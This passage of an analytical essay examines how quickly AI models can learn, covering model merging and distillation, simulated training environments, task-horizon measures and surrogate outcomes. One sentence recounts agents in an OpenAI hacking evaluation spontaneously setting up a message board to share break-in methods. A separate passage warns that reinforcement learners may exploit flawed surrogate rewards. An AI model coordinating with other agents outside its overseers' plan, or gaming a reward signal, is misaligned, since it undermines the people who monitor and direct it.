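Those specialists, however, had not changed much from the model they all started from. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They trained six specialists from one model, each with large amounts of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Their specialties ranged from following instructions to business tasks that require tools. The researchers then measured how much of the specialists' average improvement each merging method could recover in a single model of the same size.

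| Method | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| TIES, a more selective way to merge weights | 42.3% |
| Off-policy distillation | 24.2% |
| Plain on-policy distillation from six teachers | 30.0% |
| Best earlier method | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full recipe | 97.0% |

Averaging seven models moves the parameters only a seventh of the way towards each specialist. Most of the benefit for business understanding comes early on the way to the specialist, but general reasoning improves little until the parameters nearly match the specialist's, and the averaged model was worse at it than the original. Plain distillation failed because specialists with long answers dominated the training signal and nothing protected what the student already knew.

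The successful method starts from the averaged model, concentrates on questions that a specialist can answer and the original model can't, and gives each specialist equal weight. It also keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher. Without that copy, recovery after the main stage was 60.8% instead of 91.3%.

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The original model averaged 70.1 points and the specialists 73.7, a gap of only 3.6 points, and the company has not published most of the tests. Other work finds merging much easier. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a result in which weight merging recovered most of the gains and well-tuned off-policy distillation did as well as on-policy distillation. Liang and colleagues attribute such results to specialists staying close to the model they started from. If so, copies should be merged before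 they drift far, which is a second reason for Byrnes's advice to merge often.

Developers of large models already use multi-teacher distillation. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models built this way.

### Why inheritance matters to the lifetime anchor

Each person has to learn from the start. Schools and books spare children from rediscovering arithmetic, but the anchor's 32 years already include that help, and the next child needs those years again. A model has to be trained only once. Its developer can then copy the parameters onto as many machines as it owns, and every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. The anchor's 1e24 FLOP is therefore the compute needed to produce the first competent learner, and a second one needs only the compute to run it.

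The saving in waiting time can be larger still. The learner in the earlier example needed 50 rounds with a 30-day wait in each, which took about four years. A successor with a different design can't simply copy the older model's parameters, but it can learn from that model by distillation, using grades that the older model provides without any contact with the outside world. *Motif 3* (2026) switched off all rewards from the environment while distilling seven specialists into one model. Liang and colleagues' six-way merger took 585 chip hours, or about 18 hours on their 32 chips.

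Distillation can also be faster than the original learning because the student learns only the final strategy, without working through the intermediate ones. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then needed fewer than ten to distill the trained model into the original one.

Models pass on less of the broad knowledge they get from their first training on huge amounts of text. Thinking Machines considers that stage very hard to distil, so a new design may have to be trained on all of the text again. Retraining takes computation but little waiting, because the text and any recorded trajectories still exist.

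Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calls this advantage "learn once deploy many" in a reply to an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). A developer can justify giving one model far more experience than any person gets, because all its copies share the benefit. Greenblatt puts a human lifetime at perhaps 3e23 FLOP, about a third of Cotra's raw figure, so a run of 1e27 FLOP would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes. He argues that such a run would produce something vastly superhuman if a machine could learn as efficiently as the best humans with as little computation. Passing on what one model learns can therefore make up for poor sample efficiency where experience is plentiful, but it helps less when a job offers few examples.

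### Could one AI learn every job?

Greenblatt was answering an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host. Patel argues that once models can learn on the job, copies working throughout the economy could pool what they learn. One AI would in effect be "learning how to do every single job in the world", and might become superintelligent without better algorithms. In a later essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a version suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do jobs, then bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which distils them in batches.

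Patel doesn't think the models of 2025 could do this. People become useful by noticing small mistakes and adjusting, whereas a model loses what it learned in a session when that session ends. Patel considers written notes a poor substitute because nobody learns the saxophone from the notes of a previous student who failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argues that a model can read a million tokens of notes, and that its user can restart it from the same state as often as necessary. He expects memory, small fine-tunes (short bursts of extra training) and periodic retraining to make up for much of this weakness.

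Whether pooling would work depends partly on forgetting. When a network trains on something new, the updates often damage older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After Thinking Machines trained a model on its internal company documents, the model's score for knowing them rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data limited the damage, and distillation from the older version of the model then brought the scores to 41% for knowledge and 83% for following instructions.

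In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter model three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning on expert examples, each skill deteriorated once training on the next began. In their method, a version of the model that can see the expert's example grades the attempts of a version that can't. The model then learned all three skills and kept the earlier ones, though some forgetting remained. This is promising, but three skills are far fewer than the world's jobs require. The model also learned facts about natural disasters of 2025 better, with 89% of answers fully correct against 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a capable model to begin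 with, since a 3-billion-parameter version did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Even if nothing is forgotten, lessons from one job can interfere with another. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, tested this at Meta with 398 tasks in mixed order, including database queries, hands of poker and customer service for a bank. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and the lessons went into their context. One setup gave the model a single history of everything so far. Another sorted the experience into clusters, chose a suitable form of memory for each, and gave the model only the relevant memory.

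| Model | No memory | One shared history | Sorted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.401 |

Putting everything in one shared history barely helped, and it made Opus 5 slightly worse. Sorting helped all four models a great deal and cut costs by about two thirds. Roughly three quarters or more of the improvement over the shared history came from sorting, and the rest came from the choice of memory. Patel's single AI may therefore work better if it keeps its lessons sorted and indexed instead of blending them into one memory, at least while the lessons stay in text. Philip and colleagues also recall an OpenAI hacking evaluation in which separate agents set up an unplanned message board and used it to pass on ways to break into systems.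 Agents can evidently share useful discoveries when working on the same problem.

Privacy limits what the copies may share. A law firm's assistant learns from confidential files, and the firm's competitors use the same model. Federated learning, which *Federation over Text* (2026) describes as background, combines parameters from many participants without moving their data. But that again raises the difficulties of merging weights. The paper's own method condenses agents' reasoning into general insights, which should be easier to share than case files but carry less detail.

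Much of what people learn at work is also of little use elsewhere. Patel's example is a biologist who has to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, given how one lab prepares its slides. The pool loses little if a lesson that only applies in that lab stays confidential, but it loses more when records that nobody may share contain lessons in a general skill, such as negotiation.

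The closest published experiment to Patel's loop is small. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two simple text games whose rules they had to discover. The models wrote down lessons from their games, distilled the lessons into their parameters and played again. They won more often after each round, and one model's answers shrank to about 70% of their original length. The training computers needed only the records of play, not access to the games, scores or human labels. But each round used 1,280 or 6,400 games, whereas Patel wants an assistant that learns an editor's taste from a few remarks. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) still describes learning throughout a model's life as an unresolved challenge.

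Merging is therefore the more advanced of the two abilities that Patel's claim requires. Developers can combine a handful of specialist models in less than a day if the models share an ancestor. Learning a job from sparse, informal feedback is much less developed, and Patel expected in December 2025 that human-level performance might take another five to ten years. Developers could start pooling what copies learn sooner, in a cruder form, by training every week on whatever the copies had recorded.

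### What distillation cannot supply

A student model can outperform its teacher. Liu and colleagues distilled a model that scored 40% on mathematics into a student that scored 51%, and they couldn't explain why. But the answer to a mathematics problem follows from what the problem states, so a model can improve by reasoning. It can also reason its way to conclusions that nobody has drawn from existing records. If one copy has noticed a symptom and another its cause, a merged model could connect them.

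Combining what separate copies have learned can't supply facts about the world that no record implies. Neither a teacher's grades nor an average of weights contains a measurement that nobody has made. If 10,000 copies all need the same result and it takes 30 days to obtain, merging them on day 29 produces one model that still lacks it.

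## How much does simulation shorten learning for digital tasks?

Software is the most favourable case for fast learning because a computer can run both the model and the environment it learns in. To find out whether a piece of code works, a model can run it immediately. Developers can install a program on as many machines as they have, so each copy of the model gets its own installation. They can restore a saved state after each attempt, so mistakes do no lasting harm. A simulated working day can pass as fast as the processors allow, and another program can often grade the attempt as soon as it ends.

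In the formula for wall-clock time, a faster environment shortens the episodes, and automatic grading removes most of the outside delay. The number of rounds stays the same, but a thousand one-minute rounds take only about 17 hours.

### How AlphaZero practised

The board-game program AlphaZero had all of these advantages. Its neural network, which started with random parameters, took a chess position as input and estimated which moves were promising and who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used those estimates to explore several hundred continuations, and usually found a better move than the network alone. The program played both sides until the rules determined a result. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the winner of the game. The improved network guided the next games, so the program's opponent improved as fast as it did.

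By DeepMind's figures, its program played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 chips. At an hour per game, a person would need about 5,000 years of nonstop play to match that. Each chip finished a game every 3.7 seconds on average, about a thousand times as fast as that person, and the 5,000 chips played at the same time. Training updated the network's parameters 700,000 times, or more than 20 times a second. The updates drew on a pool of recent games, so they didn't have to wait for any particular game to finish.

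Few tasks are as well suited to simulation as chess. A short program can reproduce its rules exactly, and the learner can play against a copy of itself. For most digital work, somebody has to build the practice environment, and it will contain mistakes.

### Building a simulated office

An agent that practised on a real bank's website would move real money. It couldn't undo its errors, and it would see only the screen, not the bank's records. Public websites are safer, but many slow down or block automated visitors. They also change, so the same task may have a different answer on a later attempt.

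Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, in *Echoverse*, describe a system that Microsoft Research released in July 2026 to get around these problems. It contains ten imitation applications, including an email service, a bank, a health records system and a lodging marketplace. Two further collections of screens train the agent to choose dates and filter search results. Each of these twelve "worlds" combines an application, a set of tasks and a verifier, a procedure for grading the result.

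AI agents do most of the building, under human supervision. People write a handful of example scenarios, and the agents expand them into a specification and a list of claims that a machine can check, such as that a sent message appears in the recipient's inbox. The agents then generate the application and the database behind it. Other agents test every claim by operating the interface and reading the database, and repair agents fix whatever fails. A world goes forward only when at least 95% of its claims hold and no remaining fault would block its use.

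Agents then write tasks about records that exist in the database and check that each task is possible. They can read the application's source code, which helps them tell an impossible task from a hard one. To grade an attempt at booking a room, for example, the verifier compares the database before and after to check for the right booking. A language model makes the final comparison, because an answer of $288 should count as correct when the recorded amount is $287.62. It receives the outcome and the correct result, but not the agent's account of what it did. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database.

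Some faults got past these checks. In the lodging marketplace, a broken control for the number of guests made many bookings impossible. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that agents could complete from 48% to 78%. In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data and could grade only 34% of the tasks until repairs raised that to 99%. Such faults waste practice, and a model that fails because a button is broken may also learn to avoid that button in the real product, where it works.

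Pandya and colleagues first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4, a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning in five of the worlds, because a model trained only on successes never practises recovering from its own mistakes. They chose 353 tasks that the model sometimes solved, since attempts that all succeed or all fail do not show the model how to improve. The reward combined the verifier's grade with another model's judgement of whether each action had achieved anything. Each of the 50 updates used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 6,400 attempts. The success rate on tasks held out of training rose from 58.8% to 68.0%.

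The improvement amounts to 11 or 12 of the 125 held-out tasks. It comes from a single run and could easily be several points too high or too low. The held-out tasks also came from the same five applications as the practice tasks. Still, the result illustrates well how simulation saves time. In the earlier hypothetical example, fifty rounds took four years because each verdict took 30 days, whereas here a verdict required only a database check and some calls to a language model.

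### Does the practice carry over to real websites?

Pandya and colleagues also tested the model on live websites that were not used in its training. They ran this test after the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated applications, average of 14 tests | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| WebVoyager, live websites | 66.5% | 71.5% |
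| Online-Mind2Web, live websites | 40.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by about 31 percentage points in the simulations and by three to five on the live web. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the simulations, because the live tests mostly involve finding information on public pages, while the simulations teach tasks that require a login, such as making a booking or changing a record. When a simulated code-hosting site was added to an earlier version of the training mix, the model's score on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%.

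The quality of the simulation also mattered. For two live sites, the researchers compared a shallow imitation, which had short, self-contained tasks, with a deep one, in which early choices affected later steps. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the model's score fell from 80% to 75% after shallow practice but rose to 85% after deep practice. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shallow practice left the score at 48%, while deep practice raised it to 65%. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results suggest that practice in a poor simulation can make a model perform worse than it would with no practice.

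More practice in the same simulated environments soon stopped improving results on the live web, while adding new environments kept helping. As the number of recorded attempts rose from 6,400 to 20,000 in the same environments, the WebVoyager score barely changed and the Online-Mind2Web score fell by about three points. If this holds at larger scales, the supply of good environments will limit progress before the speed of practice does.

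### Ten thousand years of tasks

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how large that supply would have to be. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so it benefits if developers believe they need a great many, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check.

They start from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each problem:

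**600,000 problems × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years without a break**

The reinforcement learning took about 6e23 FLOP. Barnett and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if developers spent as much on this stage as on pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text. They put that at about 6e26 FLOP, a thousand times as much:

**5.7 years × 1,000 = 5,700 years**

They round this up to about 10,000 years and claim only that the order of magnitude is probably right. They assume that future runs will repeat each problem as often as DeepSeek did. If developers repeated each problem twice as often, they would need half as many problems.

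Barnett and colleagues compare their result of 5,700 years with large software projects such as Windows Server 2008 and the game GTA V, which they estimate took around 10,000 years of human effort each. But the 5,700 years are years of nonstop work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 25,000 years of work, so the tasks would amount to two or three such projects if the project figures are in ordinary working years.

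By the same calculation, DeepSeek used about 3e15 FLOP for each second of human task time, only three times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. At that rate, a billion seconds of tasks would take 3e24 FLOP, close to the lifetime anchor's raw figure. The match is partly luck, because the rate depends on the size of the model and the number of attempts. But the rate does show that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, unlike AlphaStar's training, already uses an amount of computation per second of human work similar to the brain's.

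A hundred thousand copies of an AI working at human speed could attempt ten thousand years of tasks once each in about five weeks. Sixteen attempts at each task would take 19 months, or two months at ten times human speed. Making the tasks is harder. GPT-3's training text represents tens of thousands of years of writing, but people had already written it for other reasons. The reinforcement learning in Echoverse used 353 tasks, while the estimate calls for 50 million hours of tasks that a computer can grade, equivalent to 600 million five-minute problems or 1.25 million 40-hour problems.

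Barnett and colleagues propose having models rebuild existing software. The model gets a detailed specification, and its program has to behave exactly like the original. The original supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write them, although good tests still take a lot of engineering. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, uses a similar exercise to test models, which can run the original program but can't see its source code. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that at least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs. That makes the exercise look practical for training, but 25 programs are very few compared with 1.25 million week-long tasks.

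### How long a task takes people, and how long it takes the AI

In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish a job that METR and Epoch AI estimated would take a person two to 17 weeks. If the person worked 40 hours a week, the model was six to 49 times as fast. People often confuse the time a model takes with the time a person would take when they discuss METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measure of AI progress.

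METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR calculates a time horizon by estimating how long each task takes a human expert and fitting a curve that relates this time to the AI's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A one-week horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are. The AI may finish them in an hour, and the horizon doesn't measure how long its training took.

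According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's latest update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The AI's own running time can fall even as horizons grow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while the older and weaker GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

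The horizons are rough, since most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

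Longer tasks slow training down, even when the AI works faster than people. The mathematics run described earlier made 120 updates in just under 12 hours. If each update had to wait for a 14-hour attempt, 120 updates would take 70 days. Developers can overlap attempts, as AlphaZero's did, or grade partial progress, but the time per attempt is no longer negligible, and running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten it.

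### Builds, tests and scarce chips

Some of the waiting in software work doesn't depend on how fast the model thinks. Programmers have to compile their code into a runnable program, called a build, and then run tests on it. For a large project, both steps can take hours. Suppose a job takes a person six hours of reading and writing and two hours of builds and tests. A model that reads and writes 50 times as fast finishes its own part in about seven minutes, but the whole job still takes more than two hours, so the model is less than four times as fast as the person overall. Even if it read and wrote instantly, the job would take two hours, a quarter of the person's time.

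Engineers can reduce these waits by dividing a test suite among many machines, rerunning only the tests that a change affects, and reusing the parts of a build that haven't changed. These methods help less when one step needs the result of another, or when a test checks whether a program stays stable for a week.

Learning to do AI research is harder to speed up, because the experiments use the same chips as the models that are learning. If 10,000 copies of a model were learning to do research, and each had to test an idea by training a small model on 1,000 chips for a day, one round of experiments would take ten million chip-days. Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, would need almost a week for each round if it did nothing else, and 50 rounds would take 11 months. The copies would learn faster if they proposed fewer experiments and chose them better. They could also run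 smaller experiments, but a method that works for a small model may fail for a large one.

### The computation that the anchor leaves out

Cotra's estimates include the computation that runs the model during training but leave out the computation that runs its environment. This omission hardly matters for text, code and images, because providing a file takes almost no computation. For video games, Cotra thought the agent and the game engine used roughly similar amounts. Cotra was less sure about rich simulated worlds but still expected the model to account for most of the total.

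This looks right for the lifetime anchor. A learner that uses as much computation as the brain needs 1e15 FLOP per subjective second, which is what an H100 can do in one second at its peak, while a simulated email service needs a small fraction of one ordinary processor. Even a simulation that used as much computation as the learner would only double the total, a small correction to an estimate that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

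The compute needed to simulate an environment matters more for the evolution anchor, because its animals need a planet to live on. Suppose their brains take 1e25 FLOP per simulated second and the environment takes another 4e24. The environment's share is about 8e9 FLOP per simulated second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which might be enough for a crude landscape. But if around 1e21 worms and similar creatures are alive at any moment, that share is only 4,000 FLOP per simulated second for each one's surroundings.

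Grading can take more computation than the simulation itself. In Echoverse, GPT-4.1 graded every action during reinforcement learning, up to 320,000 actions across 6,400 attempts of at most 50 actions each. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1, but it is probably much larger than the 9-billion-parameter model it was grading, so the grading may have used more computation than that model's attempts.

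An environment that costs little to run can still be slow. For a model to get through a thousand subjective seconds in each real second, the application has to respond a thousand times as fast as usual. Extra chips can run more copies of the application, but they don't speed up a program whose steps have to run in order. Slow responses can matter even at ordinary speeds. In Echoverse's discussion forum, agents failed every attempt at one group of 37 tasks until the builders repaired the interface and made the pages load faster. Agents then solved 36 of them.

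### Can a simulation be big enough?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks training on synthetic worlds is a mistake. He and Khurram Javed, who together founded the AI company Oak Lab, make the case in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. Any program that imitates the world must leave almost everything out, or as Sutton puts it, "any simulation of it is microscopic". No preparation can cover every place an agent might end up, so it has to keep learning wherever it is.

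Javed adds that simulations depend on people. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to understand the problem well enough to generate the right data. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulations and kept correcting them when the cars behaved differently on real roads. He has no objection to simulators that an agent builds from its own experience, because the agent can correct them itself.

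Simulation may still work, mainly because it could teach models to adapt quickly to new tasks. GPT-3 learned from such varied text that it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and Barnett and colleagues predict that practice in thousands of varied environments will do the same for agents. They don't expect those environments to contain every task a model will meet.

Echoverse provides some support. Practice with date pickers and search filters raised the model's success on unfamiliar kinds of date picker from 34% to 57%, and training on either skill improved the other. AI agents also did most of the building and repair, which weakens Javed's point about people, but they could only check a world against its specification and the tasks inside it. If the specification is wrong about how a real bank works, every check can pass and the model will still learn the wrong thing.

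The results from real work are less encouraging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the horizons on real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capabilities, and this conversion may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

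Much of the difference probably depends on whether a computer can grade the task. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But models are improving at this too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

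I think Sutton and Javed are right that simulation can't finish an agent's education, but that doesn't make simulation a mistake. A new employee's years of schooling didn't cover the company's filing system either, yet they learn it in a few weeks. The total learning time depends on how much real experience a model needs after its simulated practice. If a few dozen attempts in an unfamiliar application are enough, even slow attempts add little time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that rebuilding software would teach high-level management or planning outside narrow software domains, where the environment includes people whose reactions nobody has written into a database.

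## How can an AI learn when results take months or years?

When a company reorganises a department, its managers may not find out for a year whether the change worked. An AI that learned management by trial and reward would face the same delay. Faster chips wouldn't help, because the AI would be waiting for customers and employees to respond to the change.

Cotra measures this difficulty by effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has helped. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the original definition, which measures that experience in subjective seconds. A model predicting the next word of a text needs only about a second, because the text immediately shows whether the guess was right. For a model running a company, the horizon could be years. METR's time horizon is a different measure, of how hard a task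 a finished model can complete.

The horizon enters Cotra's formula for training computation as a multiplier:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs, each of them one horizon long. In one example, Cotra estimates what it would take to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Learning a game takes hours, so H is set at one hour. The model is larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8:

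**examples = 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e10**

**training FLOP = 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25**

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, or about $60,000 if one second of play were enough to judge a change.

Cotra suspected that a transformative model would need a horizon of months or years because it would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. No training algorithm in 2020 was nearly that efficient, so developers would have to train a model until it acquired its own way of learning, a process called meta-learning. Natural selection produced efficient learners in a similar way, and an animal with a slightly better brain needed most of a generation to benefit from it. Comparing how well two models learn a profession may likewise require letting both try, which could take months or years.

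Copies of the AI can divide up the 65 billion examples, but the updates must happen one after another, and each takes at least one horizon. With a one-year horizon, the minimum of 278 updates in the earlier example would take 278 years at human speed, or 20 days at 5,000 times human speed. That is why Cotra expected training on multi-year horizons to run thousands of times faster than real time, with very little input from people.

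### Ways to get feedback sooner

The formula assumes that the model learns long tasks by doing them and waiting for the result. Cotra also listed ways around this.

A model can learn by imitating experts, and it gets immediate feedback by comparing each of its actions with what an expert did in the same situation. An experienced doctor's habits reflect decades of seeing how patients fared, and a model that imitates the doctor can benefit from that experience without waiting decades itself. But imitation can't show whether an action that no expert has tried would work better.

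People can also reward behaviour that they expect to bring good results later. Small children brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they would notice the effect on their teeth. Human approval is slow to collect, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict it. If good work is easier to recognise than to produce, a modest number of human ratings can train the reward model, which then grades far more attempts. The method depends on people knowing what will work in the long run, and they often don't know whether a new business strategy will succeed.

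Long deliberation can be broken into short steps. An owner deciding whether to sell a company considers the offer, then what the company is worth, then its prospects of finding more customers. A model could learn to make single steps well, string thousands of them together, and then train on the conclusions until it can reach them directly. AlphaZero learned chess this way, with search as the long deliberation. But everything that determines the outcome in chess is on the board, whereas the owner can't work out just by reasoning longer whether customers will like next year's product.

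Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. For example, a model that practises addition with more and more digits will probably do best by learning the rules of addition, which work for any number of digits.

And some long-term lessons may be so simple that a few examples are enough. Cotra imagines an agent with a complicated body that gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk takes a great many short examples, while learning to keep going left takes very few long ones. Suppose there are a million examples of one step and 100 examples of 10,000 steps:

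**average horizon = (1,000,000 × 1 + 100 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000,100 ≈ 2 steps**

OpenAI's Dota program became very strong even though it was trained to look only about two minutes ahead in games that lasted about 20 minutes. Its fast combat may have made up for its mediocre strategy.

### An average of four years, or of 15 minutes

Most jobs need skills on many timescales, so Cotra tried a simple model of the mixture. It has ten levels, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. A share q of the data goes to the shortest level, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on, and the longest level gets whatever is left. A high q means short practice teaches most of what the longer tasks require. Cotra worked out the average horizon for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the middle row follows from the same model.

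| q | Share of examples lasting 32 years | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |

Moving q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the computation by a factor of 150,000. Nobody knows the true value of q, or whether the data would follow this pattern. Cotra at first leaned towards the view that long tasks dominate, because if even 1% of the data must have a one-year horizon, the average horizon is at least three and a half days. By the end of the investigation, Cotra was very uncertain.

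The average determines the cost of the chips, but the longest examples determine the wait. Even at q = 0.8, one example in two million lasts 32 years, and a learner running at human speed would have to wait for it to finish. To save time as well as money, developers have to remove the longest examples, speed them up, or find a way to learn from them before they end.

### Learning before the result arrives

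The standard tool for this is the critic, the second network that judges progress during a task. Researchers call its estimate of how well things will turn out a value function. The critic can learn from its own later predictions:

**error = reward received in between + later prediction − earlier prediction**

Suppose an agent runs an online shop. On Monday the critic predicts another $100,000 of profit by the end of the year. The agent raises its prices, makes $300 that day and loses several regular customers. On Tuesday the critic predicts $90,000. The error is 300 + 90,000 − 100,000 = −$9,700. Without waiting for the year-end results, training makes the agent less likely to raise prices in situations like Monday's and lowers the critic's profit estimate for them.

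However, the critic must already have learned that losing regular customers is expensive. An untrained critic's predictions are arbitrary, so correcting one towards another teaches it nothing about shops. The information has to come from years whose results are already known, or from a related business. According to *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by the founders of the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning, the drawback of updating before an attempt ends is that any systematic error in the critic passes into the model it trains.

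Statisticians have a method closely related to the critic, called the surrogate index. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a late one. Susan Athey and other economists proposed combining many such measurements. Analysts take old records that include both the early measurements and the final outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements. They then apply the formula to the early results of a new experiment.

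Predicting long-term results from early signs can work very well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index, which combines such signs, to estimate how an intervention changed revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach, so the saving of 17 months depended on the right combination of early signs. Using short-run revenue alone is nevertheless a common kind of shortcut. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, the simplest surrogate is the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

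*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for the method to be valid. No hidden factor can affect both who gets the treatment and how they fare. The early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the final outcome. The relation between the early measurements and the final outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

When these conditions fail, the index can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a video service tries sensational headlines. In its old records, people who watched more also stayed subscribed longer, mostly because they already liked the service. The headlines raise viewing, so the index predicts longer subscriptions, but viewers feel cheated and leave. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this pattern, which statisticians call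 the surrogate paradox.

An imperfect surrogate may still be worth using. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and shorter tests outweighs the greater reliability of measuring long-term effects. But Netflix was choosing among changes that people had designed, whereas a reinforcement learner searches for whatever raises its reward, including sensational headlines. It is therefore more likely to find cases where the surrogate fails to predict the real outcome. Developers would have to keep checking the surrogate against real outcomes. They can do this during training, but if a check fails after a year, they may have to correct what the AI learned in that year.

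### When waits can overlap

A learner that has no good surrogate can still use the waiting time. Imagine an AI that makes 1,000 forecasts a day, each about something six months away. After the first six months, 1,000 results arrive every day, and after two years it has about 550,000 results. But if it changes its method in response to the first results, it needs another six months to see whether the change helped, so in two years it can make and test only three such changes one after another.

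The theory of delayed feedback has a similar split. Take a row of slot machines with fixed average payouts, where each result arrives 30 plays late. The player decides on slightly old information and repeats some mistakes for longer, but the extra loss depends on the delay and doesn't keep growing with the number of plays. Delay is more harmful if the payouts can change in any way at all. One safe method is then to run 31 learners in rotation, so that each one sees its last result before its next turn. If the regret of a single learner grows with the square root of its turns, the total over T plays is:

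**31 × √(T ÷ 31) = √(31 × T)**

This is about 5.6 times the regret without delay, however long the game lasts. When later situations depend on earlier choices, as with the 100-digit lock, a learner can't as easily make useful plays while it waits for results.

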